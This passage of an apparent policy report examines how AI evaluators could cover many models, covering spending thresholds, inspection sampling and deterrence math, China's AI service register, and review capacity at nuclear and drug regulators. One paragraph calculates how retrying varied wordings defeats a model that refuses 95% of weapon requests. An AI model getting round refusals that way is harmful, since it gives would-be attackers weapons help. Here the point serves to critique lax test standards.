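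Another advantage of a spending threshold is that cheaper chips don't by themselves push more companies over it, whereas they do push more models over a compute threshold. If the industry kept growing, more companies would still cross the $1 billion threshold, but more slowly than models would cross a compute threshold.

California and New York have adopted a hybrid. Training one large model brings a company under the law, its revenue determines how much it has to do, and some of its duties concern the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of design a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the faults of compute thresholds. Because both laws use revenue rather than spending, a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would have only the lighter duties. Under the spending rule, it would be fully covered once it spent more than $1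 billion in a year.

One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious. Their reply is convincing, and the California law, as reproduced in AGORA, already combines affiliates' revenue.

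Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that the rule could miss dangerous models from smaller companies. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, the size of its developer would not matter. They admit they have no very good answer. If only a few smaller firms were building such models, a second set of rules could cover them. Otherwise, they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. California's legislature saw the same gap and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day need another law.

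A company that has to report the dangerous abilities it finds may also still prefer not to look for them, though this incentive is weaker because the company would have to disclose how hard it had looked. Requiring an independent audit would help, but only if there were enough auditors to do the work.

Even when the rule works as intended, it selects companies rather than models. A covered developer might release four models in a year, update each twice and use several more internally. Evaluators with time for only two full examinations would still have to choose which models to examine.

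## What can random and risk-based inspection cover?

A random sample of a few hundred models can show roughly how common a fault is, however many models there are. The prospect of an inspection can also deter developers from breaking the rules. But sampling is a poor way to find a single dangerous model. In AI, it works best when there are many similar things to check and someone can still correct a fault after it is found.

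Random sampling means choosing what to inspect by chance, so that every item has a known probability of selection. Risk-based sampling means inspecting more often where the expected harm or the chance of a violation is higher. AISI used risk-based sampling in its early practice, when it picked models by their estimated risk.

### The chance of catching a bad model

Suppose a website hosts 1,000 derivatives of an open-weight model, and the makers of ten of them have removed the model's safeguards against helping with cyber-attacks. An evaluator tests 100 derivatives chosen at random. Assume for now that the test is never wrong.

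Call the number of derivatives *N*, the number of defective ones *D* and the size of the sample *n*. The easiest way to find the chance of catching at least one defective derivative is to work out the chance of catching none. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, and C(*N* − *D*, *n*) of them avoid every defective derivative. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore:

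1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

For this example the answer is 65.3%. A simpler formula comes very close. Each defective derivative has a chance of *n*/*N*, or 10%, of being in the sample, and so a 90% chance of escaping. If the ten escaped or not independently of one another, all ten would escape with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In general, the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

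1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ

This gives 65.1%, which is slightly too low because the sample has a fixed size. When one defective derivative is left out of the sample, the others are slightly more likely to be in it.

For a 95% chance of detection, (1 − *n*/*N*)¹⁰ must be no more than 0.05. The tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so the evaluator can leave out at most 74.1% of the derivatives and has to inspect 259. The exact formula gives 258. Nuclear inspectors also use an approximation, and Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that it never exceeds the exact sample size by more than three in any case relevant to their work.

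| Derivatives | Defective | Inspected | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 259 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 95% |
| 500 | 5 | 100 | 67% |
| 500 | 1 | 100 | 20% |
| 620,000 | 6,200 | 300 | 95% |
| 620,000 | 10 | 160,000 | 95% |

The last two rows use a population of 620,000, the approximate number of derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026. If 1% of them were defective, an evaluator would need only about 300 inspections, hardly more than for a population of 1,000. But if just ten were defective, the evaluator would have to inspect 160,000. A clean sample of 300 is good evidence that fewer than 1% of the derivatives are defective, but 1% is still 6,200 models.

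The two rows for 500 derivatives show the effect of having fewer models. If half of the derivatives disappear, including half of the defective ones, the chance of catching a defective one barely changes, from 65% to 67%. There are also five fewer defective models, but that benefit comes from the reduction itself, not from better inspection. If only one derivative is defective and it remains after the reduction, the chance of catching it doubles from 10% to 20%. Having fewer models therefore makes sampling much more effective only if the models that disappear are mostly harmless.

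### When the test misses defects

Real tests miss things. If a test recognises a defective model with probability *s*, the chance of catching at least one becomes approximately:

1 − (1 − *sn*/*N*)ᴰ

If a test misses half of the defects, inspecting 100 of the original 1,000 derivatives gives about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the ten defective ones, and a 95% chance requires 518 inspections. If the test misses three-quarters of the defects, even inspecting all 1,000 derivatives gives only a 94% chance. Inspectors in other fields allow for missed defects. For example, the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for checking plant shipments, includes "efficacy of detection" among the factors that determine the sample size.

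The formula assumes that the test misses each defect independently, which is optimistic for AI. All ten derivatives may come from the same recipe and respond only to a trick that the evaluator has not thought of. Suppose the test has a 50% chance of working on all of them and a 50% chance of working on none. The chance of catching one is then half of 65%, or about 33%, and more inspections cannot raise it above 50%.

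False alarms add to the evaluator's work. A sample of 100 derivatives would contain one defective derivative on average. If the test wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, it would raise about two false alarms, and the evaluator would need to examine the three flagged derivatives for longer to find the defective one.

### How nuclear inspectors decide what to sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It cannot measure every container, so it plans inspections around a "significant quantity" of missing material, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that expert advisers proposed numbers in 1977 for this quantity, how quickly the agency should detect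 a diversion, how likely it should be to detect one, and how often it could tolerate a false alarm. The advisers described the numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, describe how the agency gets from such goals to a sample:

1. Inspectors divide the declared material into groups, or strata, of similar items.
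2. For each stratum, they consider every way of taking one significant quantity, from emptying a few containers to skimming a little from hundreds.
3. They calculate the chance of detecting each of these, which depends on whether the sample includes a tampered container and whether the measurement is precise enough to reveal the loss.
4. They assume that the thief will choose the method with the lowest chance of detection, and make the samples large enough to reach the target even then.

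Large thefts from a few containers are easy to measure, but inspectors who check only a sample of containers are likely to miss them. When small amounts are taken from many containers, the sample will probably include an affected one, but the loss is hard to measure. The IAEA therefore combines crude checks on many items with precise checks on a few. According to Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure a container from outside are typically accurate to within 1% to 10%, while laboratory analysis of a sample of the material is accurate to within 0.1% to 1%.

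Bevill and colleagues work through an invented but realistic enrichment plant, where a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 in enriched uranium. The plant has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors measure 25 of them crudely, 12 more precisely and 7 very precisely. A thief who nearly emptied one cylinder would get 59.8 kg and would face a detection probability of 8.8%, because inspectors measure 44 of the 500. Taking the remaining 15.2 kg from a second enriched cylinder would increase the risk. The thief does better to take the rest from the plant's depleted uranium, where the chance of detection is 2.6%, and enrich it later. The chance that inspectors notice at least one of the two thefts is then:

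1 − (1 − 0.088) × (1 − 0.026) ≈ 11.2%

Inspectors who looked at each stratum separately would overestimate their chance of catching this thief. An overseer of AI models could make the same mistake by sampling fine-tuned, merged and compressed models separately, since someone with a dangerous derivative could present it as whichever type the overseer checks least.

AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's 75 kg threshold. Nobody has settled how much help with a cyber-attack a derivative model must give to count as "defective", and without that definition an overseer cannot calculate how many derivatives to inspect. The IAEA's numbers began as provisional guidelines, so an AI institute could also start with rough ones.

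### How inspection deters

Inspections can also change the behaviour of developers that nobody inspects. Suppose a developer would gain *G* by breaking a rule, such as skipping a required safety test to launch a month early. The evaluator inspects with probability *p*, and a developer that gets caught pays a penalty *F*. If the developer cares only about money and keeps the gain even when caught, it will comply when:

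*pF* > *G*

If a developer gains $1 million from a violation and has a 10% chance of being inspected, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. If the inspection misses half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed $20 million. A smaller penalty is enough if regulators can also take away the gain, for instance by withdrawing the model.

Existing fines look weak by this measure. With a 10% chance of inspection, the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53 would deter only violations worth less than $100,000 to the developer, even if inspections always caught them. A frontier developer would probably gain far more than that by launching a month early, although bad publicity could cost it more than the fine.

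Deterrence also works only if the violator can be identified and knows they are breaking the rules. The anonymous author of a derivative model on Hugging Face has little reason to fear a fine, and a developer that believes its model is safe will release it regardless of the penalty. The threat of inspection can push a developer to run the required tests and report the results truthfully, but it cannot help those tests detect dangers that nobody knows how to look for.

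### Inspection games and unpredictability

So far the evaluator has inspected at a fixed rate. In practice, evaluators and developers each respond to what they expect the other to do. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Here is a simple version with illustrative payoffs in millions of dollars:

| | Evaluator inspects | Evaluator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | Developer 0, evaluator −0.3 | Developer 0, evaluator 0 |
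| **Developer violates** | Developer −9, evaluator −0.3 | Developer +1, evaluator −30 |

An inspection costs $300,000, the low end of the price range for a basic audit. A violation earns the developer $1 million and brings a $10 million penalty if the evaluator inspects. An undetected violation does $30 million of harm, which counts as the evaluator's loss.

No predictable pair of choices is stable. If the evaluator always inspects, the developer complies, and the inspections seem a waste of money. If the evaluator then stops inspecting, the developer starts violating. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The developer is indifferent between complying and violating when the chance of inspection is 1/10, or 10%. The evaluator is indifferent between inspecting and not when the chance of a violation is 0.3/30, or 1%.

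Doubling the penalty would not reduce violations in this equilibrium. The evaluator would inspect half as often, and the developer would still violate 1% of the time. The violation rate depends on the cost of inspecting and the harm from a missed violation, because these determine when inspection is worthwhile for the evaluator.

The evaluator can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If it announces an 11% chance of inspection and draws lots to decide whether to inspect, a developer that violates loses $100,000 on average, so the developer always complies. The inspections then cost the evaluator an average of $33,000 per developer, compared with an expected loss of $300,000 in the equilibrium without commitment. This commitment is hard to keep because an evaluator that never finds a violation will be tempted to cut inspections, or its funders will cut them. A law requiring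 a fixed number of random inspections would help.

Random selection matters because developers can break the rules safely when they know they won't be inspected. Suppose the evaluator can inspect one of ten developers each year. If it goes in alphabetical order, nine know each year that they won't be inspected. If it chooses at random, each faces a 10% chance of inspection, and a penalty of more than ten times the gain from breaking the rules deters them all.

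Random inspection need not give every company the same chance of being inspected. Suppose two of the ten companies would gain $4 million from a violation and the other eight would gain $500,000, with a penalty of $10 million. Inspecting each of the first two with a probability just over 40% and each of the others with a probability just over 5% would deter all ten, with an average of about 1.2 inspections a year. With equal probabilities, deterring all ten would take about four inspections a year. A good scheme therefore sets each company's probability of inspection according to risk, then uses those probabilities to pick targets at random. Every company should have some chance of being inspected, or violators will try to look like the companies that the evaluator ignores.

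### Random visits to Californian workplaces

Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether inspections work. Inspectors often go where they expect trouble, so the places they visit may have more accidents than the places they don't. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate for this kind of reason. Selecting workplaces for inspection at random avoids this problem.

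Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that had random safety inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but that the state had not picked. In testimony to the US Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales.

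This is good evidence that an inspection helps the place that receives it. We can learn little from it about deterrence, because both groups already faced a possible random inspection. The closest equivalent in AI would be to choose at random which models get an extra outside test, then compare their later incidents with those of the rest. There are too few frontier models for that, but it might work with developers of smaller models.

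### Danish tax audits and the threat of an audit

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, tested the effect of threatening inspection. Their Danish sample had 42,784 taxpayers, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

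Kleven and colleagues found that the letters changed people's self-reported income, and that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. The simple model of deterrence predicts this.

The audits also found an evasion rate of only 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had reported to the authorities. NBER's summary attributes Denmark's low overall evasion more to this reporting than to honesty. For AI, this suggests an overseer should first look for facts that someone other than the developer can supply. A cloud company could report how much computing power a customer used, and an outside laboratory could send its test results straight to the regulator. Inspectors could then concentrate on claims that only the developer can make, such as what its unreleased models can do.

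### Extra inspections of factories in Gujarat

In Gujarat, India, random inspections were much less effective than inspections that officials chose themselves. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment that covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for plants in the treatment group, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

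This is probably because the regulator already had a rough idea of which plants polluted most. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters. In the final version, they used a statistical model to compare the two methods and concluded that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

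That figure comes from a simulation based on the experiment, not from a direct comparison of two groups of plants. It doesn't contradict the Californian result, because Levine and colleagues compared an inspection with no inspection, whereas in Gujarat the random visits supplemented a system in which inspectors already visited the worst offenders.

Targeted inspections worked better than random ones even though the regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. An AI institute knows a lot about frontier developers, including their earlier models, test scores and recent incidents, and it should use this information to decide which of them to inspect. It knows much less about the hundreds of thousands of derivatives. Even for frontier developers, a few random inspections are worthwhile because they show what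 targeted inspections miss.

### China's register of AI services

China has the largest official system for checking AI services before the public can use them. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess and file any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use an already filed model, for example through an API.

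The register is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025, or about 37 a month. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing, or more than 66 a month. That is far faster than AISI's early pace of about 15 models a year, but the work is very different. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) also notes that the Chinese figures do not count models or companies. One model can support several services.

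Separating filing from registration is meant to avoid repeated work. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* explains that a company that merely calls a filed model, or gives it new instructions and documents to search, normally goes through the lighter registration. A company that trains its own model, or puts an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public, generally has to file. Substantial fine-tuning can also require a new filing, but no published rule sets the threshold. The EU's one-third rule is clearer, though it would miss many small but dangerous changes that Chinese officials could in principle catch.

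A national standard in force since November 2025 describes how to assess a service. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) prescribes samples and pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
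| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The assessor draws the questions at random from larger banks. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions, and all the banks need updating at least monthly. For the test in the fourth row, a model has to answer ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so that it can't pass by refusing everything sensitive.

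These samples are large enough for their purpose. A model that answers acceptably 88% of the time has only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 random questions, while one that does so 92% of the time has about a 99% chance. But the standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. If a company trains on the same questions that the assessor later asks, a high score will be weak evidence of how the model handles other questions.

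An acceptable answer avoids all 31 risks on the standard's list. The first eight include inciting subversion of the state, undermining national unity and spreading false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine. The prescribed tests do not measure whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack or help someone make a biological weapon. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such standards as a response to leaders' worries about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

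Pass marks like these would be dangerous in tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. Suppose a model passes by refusing 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting an answer. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, where the harm grows with the number of failures, but a single failure may be enough to help someone make a weapon.

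The system can handle so many services partly because companies do much of the testing themselves. The standard is written mainly for service providers, though regulators and outside assessors can also use it. Its translators at CSET doubt that the stricter requirements can be enforced, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models. Filing in Beijing still took two months on average as of February 2026, even after the city had reduced the time, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

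China also checks for services that are missing from the register. Mondaq reports that failure to file or register was one of the main targets of a campaign that began in April 2026. In its first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That is over six times the number of entries in the two registers combined, although the campaign also covered other offences.

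*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes a similar pattern in American testing agreements, since both governments want to see powerful models early in case enforcement after release comes too late. It stresses that China's system is tied to control of information, while the American one concerns national security. An overseer could borrow China's method of using fixed samples, published pass marks and a lighter procedure for products built on a model that officials have already checked, but it would need different test questions.

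### Where sampling suits AI

Derivatives are the obvious candidates for random inspection because there are so many. An evaluator could draw a few hundred at random to estimate how many have lost their safeguards, then repeat this each year to see whether the share is rising. It could also make each derivative's chance of selection proportional to its downloads. If it found no defects in 300 such draws, it could be about 95% confident that defective models made up less than 1% of downloads. This would cover ordinary use well, but it would probably miss a dangerous derivative with 50 downloads.

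Random inspection makes it harder to hide a faulty update to a closed model among many others. Suppose a developer makes 20 substantial updates a year, two of which weaken a safeguard. An evaluator that retests four at random has about a 37% chance of catching at least one of the two. If the developer does not know which four the evaluator will choose, it has a reason to take care over all 20. Because the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can repair or withdraw it for all users once the evaluator finds a fault.

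Evaluators can also make unannounced checks on deployed systems through ordinary customer accounts. The developer could not prepare a special version for the test, and the results would reflect the filters and tools that customers have. These checks would not cover models that only the company's staff can use.

Random inspection may work best on developers' test records. Suppose a developer reports 5,000 test runs and has falsified 100 of them. An auditor who re-runs 100 chosen at random has about an 87% chance of including at least one false record. The auditor should choose only after the developer has handed over the complete list, so that the developer can't correct the selected records first. If the developer falsified only the most important result, the chance would fall to 2%. The auditor should therefore always check the most important results and sample the rest.

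### Where sampling fails

Sampling fails when a single item could cause a disaster that nobody can undo. The clearest case is releasing a powerful open-weight model. If 24 frontier models appear in a year, one of them is dangerous and evaluators pick 12 at random, there is a 50% chance that they won't test it. Choosing by risk would improve the odds only if the danger is visible before the test. Nuclear inspectors tighten their checks before material goes out of reach. Before a plant loads spent fuel into a storage cask that inspectors cannot easily open, the IAEA requires a sampling plan with a high probability of detecting a diversion.

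Punishing a developer after it releases the weights of a dangerous model does not help much, because a fine cannot recall the weights and the developer may not have known about the danger. To prevent such a release, an evaluator has to test that particular model beforehand. Random inspection can reduce the time evaluators spend on derivatives, updates and records, but it cannot reduce the number of irreversible releases that each need a full examination.

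## Has regulators' review capacity limited new designs in nuclear power, aviation and medicine?

A shortage of reviewers clearly limited new medicines in the United States, where drug reviews sped up after manufacturers' fees paid for more staff. It would also have severely limited new aircraft if the aviation regulator had not let manufacturers' own employees do most of the checking. The evidence is weaker for nuclear power, because unfinished designs and high construction costs seem to have held back new reactors more than a shortage of reviewers did.

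A review can be slow because the regulator has too few staff, because the applicant hasn't finished its work, or because the standard requires tests that take years. If the regulator is short of staff, complete applications wait in a queue, and hiring shortens it. Hiring does little to speed up a review that is waiting on an unfinished design or a five-year clinical trial.

### How the United States licenses a reactor

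Building a commercial reactor in the United States requires permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing* (2023), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes two routes. Under the older route, a company applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis, then for an operating licence with a final one. Under the newer route, a single combined licence covers both steps. An independent committee of experts also reviews the application, and the NRC must hold a public hearing.

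A designer can also ask the NRC to certify a reactor design for up to 15 years. Companies that choose the design can then apply to build it without reopening most of the questions about its safety. NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the staff hours that past reviews took:

| Decision | Average staff hours | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Design certification | 179,395 | 108,000 to 257,104 |
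| Combined licence | 89,261 | 44,269 to 178,160 |
| Early approval of a site | 29,104 | 14,626 to 64,940 |
| Amendment to a licence | 263 | 30 to 1,819 |

Certifying one design takes about 100 person-years, or roughly what all of AISI's technical staff could do in a year.

These figures offer some support for having fewer designs. At the average review times, ten plants that share one certified design would need about 1.1 million hours of review, while ten plants with ten different designs would need 2.7 million. The NRC introduced design certification in 1989 partly to encourage standard designs. Certification is the closest any of the three regulators has come to the policy of fewer models, and it works by reducing the review time for plants that share a design, while still allowing other designs.

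### What held up NuScale?

The American company NuScale designed a small water-cooled reactor that needs no pumps to circulate water through its core. It applied for certification at the end of 2016. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished their safety review in August 2020, and the rule certifying the design was published in January 2023, according to the Federal Register's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). The process took six years, but the last 29 months came after the staff had finished their technical work. More engineers at the NRC would probably not have shortened those months much.

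NuScale did far more work on its application than the NRC did in reviewing it. World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval* reports that NuScale spent over $500 million and 2 million labour hours developing the information for its application. The application ran to more than 12,000 pages, with another 2 million pages of supporting material. The first phase of the NRC's review took 115,000 hours, according to Modern Power Systems. NuScale had bought 43,000 hours of NRC staff time before it applied, according to Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*.

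The NRC bills applicants by the hour. NEI (2018), the nuclear industry's policy body, reported that NuScale had paid $12 million before applying and expected the review to cost another $55 million to $65 million. At the top of that range, total fees would be about 15% of the $500 million. NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) similarly explains that most of an $800 million estimate for a different project, which some people had taken for the price of a licence, would have gone on developing and testing the design.

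The best account of the delays is the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). The staff kept to their planned 42 months, so NuScale's application did not sit in a queue, although a larger staff might have planned a shorter review. NuScale applied before finishing its design. For example, it had not completed the required piping design, and tests of its emergency cooling valves led to redesigns during the review. The NRC tracked 29 especially difficult issues. It had proposed that NuScale answer questions within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60, then met the 60-day limit about 70% of the time on the main application.

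The NRC also criticised its own handling of the review. It had divided the work among specialist branches whose reviewers did not always know how much a component mattered to the safety of the whole reactor, so they spent too long on some minor matters. It never gave NuScale an estimate of the hours the review would take, and it exceeded its own internal estimates. These problems reflect poor use of reviewers' time more than a shortage of reviewers, though the applicant still pays for that time.

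An agency writing about its own performance has a reason to share the blame. NuScale complained that the NRC's demands had steadily grown from one applicant to the next, without anyone considering whether the additions improved safety. NEI also thought the staff had asked for more than they needed. Hiring more reviewers would not have resolved these complaints, because they were about how much the NRC required. *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization* (Gilbert, White and Greenwald, 2021) argues for faster licensing but still attributes the long reviews to inefficiency by both the NRC and applicants.

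### The NRC lost reviewers when applications fell

Between 2016 and 2021, the number of NRC staff working on licensing new reactors fell by an average of 16% a year, according to GAO. Over five years, that adds up to a loss of more than half. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) attributes the agency's shrinking budget to plant closures and a lack of applications. The NRC has to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, so it cannot easily hire reviewers before applications arrive.

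The argument that fewer AI models would each get a deeper examination assumes that the number of reviewers wouldn't fall too. When the NRC had fewer designs to review, it ended up with fewer reviewers. A tax-funded institute such as AISI is less likely to lose reviewers for this reason.

By 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was holding early discussions with 16 developers of new reactor designs and formally reviewing three applications. It had started to give each application a dedicated team, but one person the Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed doubted there would be enough teams once several applications arrived together. GAO's *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023) recommended that the agency measure whether its hiring incentives worked. In April 2025 the NRC said it was developing such measures and expected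 to finish by September 2026.

### Cheaper hours and an 18-month deadline

Congress first lowered the price of review. Under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, the NRC has charged applicants with advanced reactors $148 an hour since October 2025, instead of $318. This cuts the cost of a certification that takes the average number of hours from $57 million to under $27 million. The lower rate helps a start-up with no revenue, but it doesn't give the NRC more reviewers.

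In May 2025 President Trump's order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* directed the NRC to set a deadline of no more than 18 months for deciding whether a company may build and operate a new reactor of any type. Caps on the fees the NRC can charge enforce the deadline, so a slow review would cost the agency money. The order also tells the agency to cut staff, as the State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) notes.

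Reviews have since become faster. The NRC approved a second NuScale design in May 2025, two months early, though that review was nearly over when Trump signed the order. On 29 September 2026, the NRC permitted the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, to build a small reactor at Clinch River. *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports that the review took 14 months and finished four months early. The NRC soon permitted a gas-cooled reactor, the third advanced reactor it had cleared for construction that year (NRC, 2026).

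The 14 months at Clinch River should not be compared directly with the 42 for NuScale. A construction permit rests on a preliminary analysis, and the operator still needs a second licence before it can load fuel. The NRC had also approved the Clinch River site in 2019. The design resembles reactors the company already runs, according to BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor*, and the project can draw on work in Ontario, where another company is using the same design.

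Still, the agency beat its own schedule after years of shrinking, which suggests that a shortage of reviewers was not the main reason for earlier delays. It may also have been faster because it now examines designs less thoroughly. Nobody can check this against operating experience yet, because Clinch River will not produce commercial power until about December 2033.

### Old reactors and new ones

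The NRC's procedures favour familiar designs. The average licence amendment takes 263 hours, less than a six-hundredth of the time for a new certification. Many amendments are trivial, but even the longest took only 1,819 hours. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024) says that the licensing routes suit conventional large water-cooled reactors. Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* argues from the difficulty of licensing a smaller version of that kind of reactor that more novel designs will fare worse. The gas-cooled reactor that received its permit in 2026 was the first of its type to do so in nearly 60 years.

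But of the 14 new reactors the NRC has licensed under the combined process since the mid-1990s, only two have been completed, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project in 2023 as its expected cost rose. If review had been the main obstacle, companies would have built more of the reactors that had already passed it.

### Drug reviews before and after user fees

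A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States usually tests it in animals and then in three phases of trials with people. It then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose doctors, chemists and statisticians judge whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. A shortage of reviewers delays that decision, but hiring more cannot shorten the trials, which often take years.

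In 1991 drugs spent an average of 33 months in review. The following year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviews. In return, the agency committed to review deadlines. By 2001 the average review time had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs.

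The extra staff and the deadlines arrived together, so the fall in review times does not show which had more effect. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues tried to separate the two effects in a 2003 article in *Health Affairs*. They found that reviews got faster as the number of FDA staff grew, whether fees or taxes paid the salaries. This is the most direct evidence from the three industries that reviewers' time was the limit.

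### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

Deadlines might lead reviewers to approve drugs before resolving every doubt. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because companies withdraw few drugs.

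The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections, said that the FDA's records also contained errors, and stood by his conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a later severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably.

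A second objection is that the deadline may not be what causes the later safety problems. Drugs with doubtful safety raise more questions and take longer to review, so they may be more likely to reach the deadline, and they would cause more trouble later even if nobody had rushed. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, makes a related criticism of a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues, arguing that it left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. All three critics worked at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

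Faster review seems to have done little harm overall. In 2002 Congress's audit office found that companies had withdrawn 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before user fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Rushing to meet a deadline could still be dangerous without changing the withdrawal rate much, since most approvals do not come at the last minute. Carpenter and colleagues concluded, in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews efficient without the added risk. An AI evaluator with a fixed 30 days per model would face the same problem, and would be most likely to run out of time on the hardest cases.

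The FDA has recently lost staff while promising to go faster. In April 2025 the US health department cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency but said drug reviewers would keep theirs. That June KalVista, a small drug company, announced that a heavy workload and limited resources would cause the FDA to miss its deadline for deciding on the company's treatment for a rare swelling disease. The FDA approved the drug in July. A delay of a few weeks to one drug is weak evidence of the cuts' overall effect.

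The FDA has also introduced a voucher program in which it promises some companies a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. Congressman Jake Auchincloss objected that the agency had not explained how it would meet that schedule or who would do the reviews. If the same reviewers handle these drugs, other applicants may wait longer.

### New drugs and modified devices

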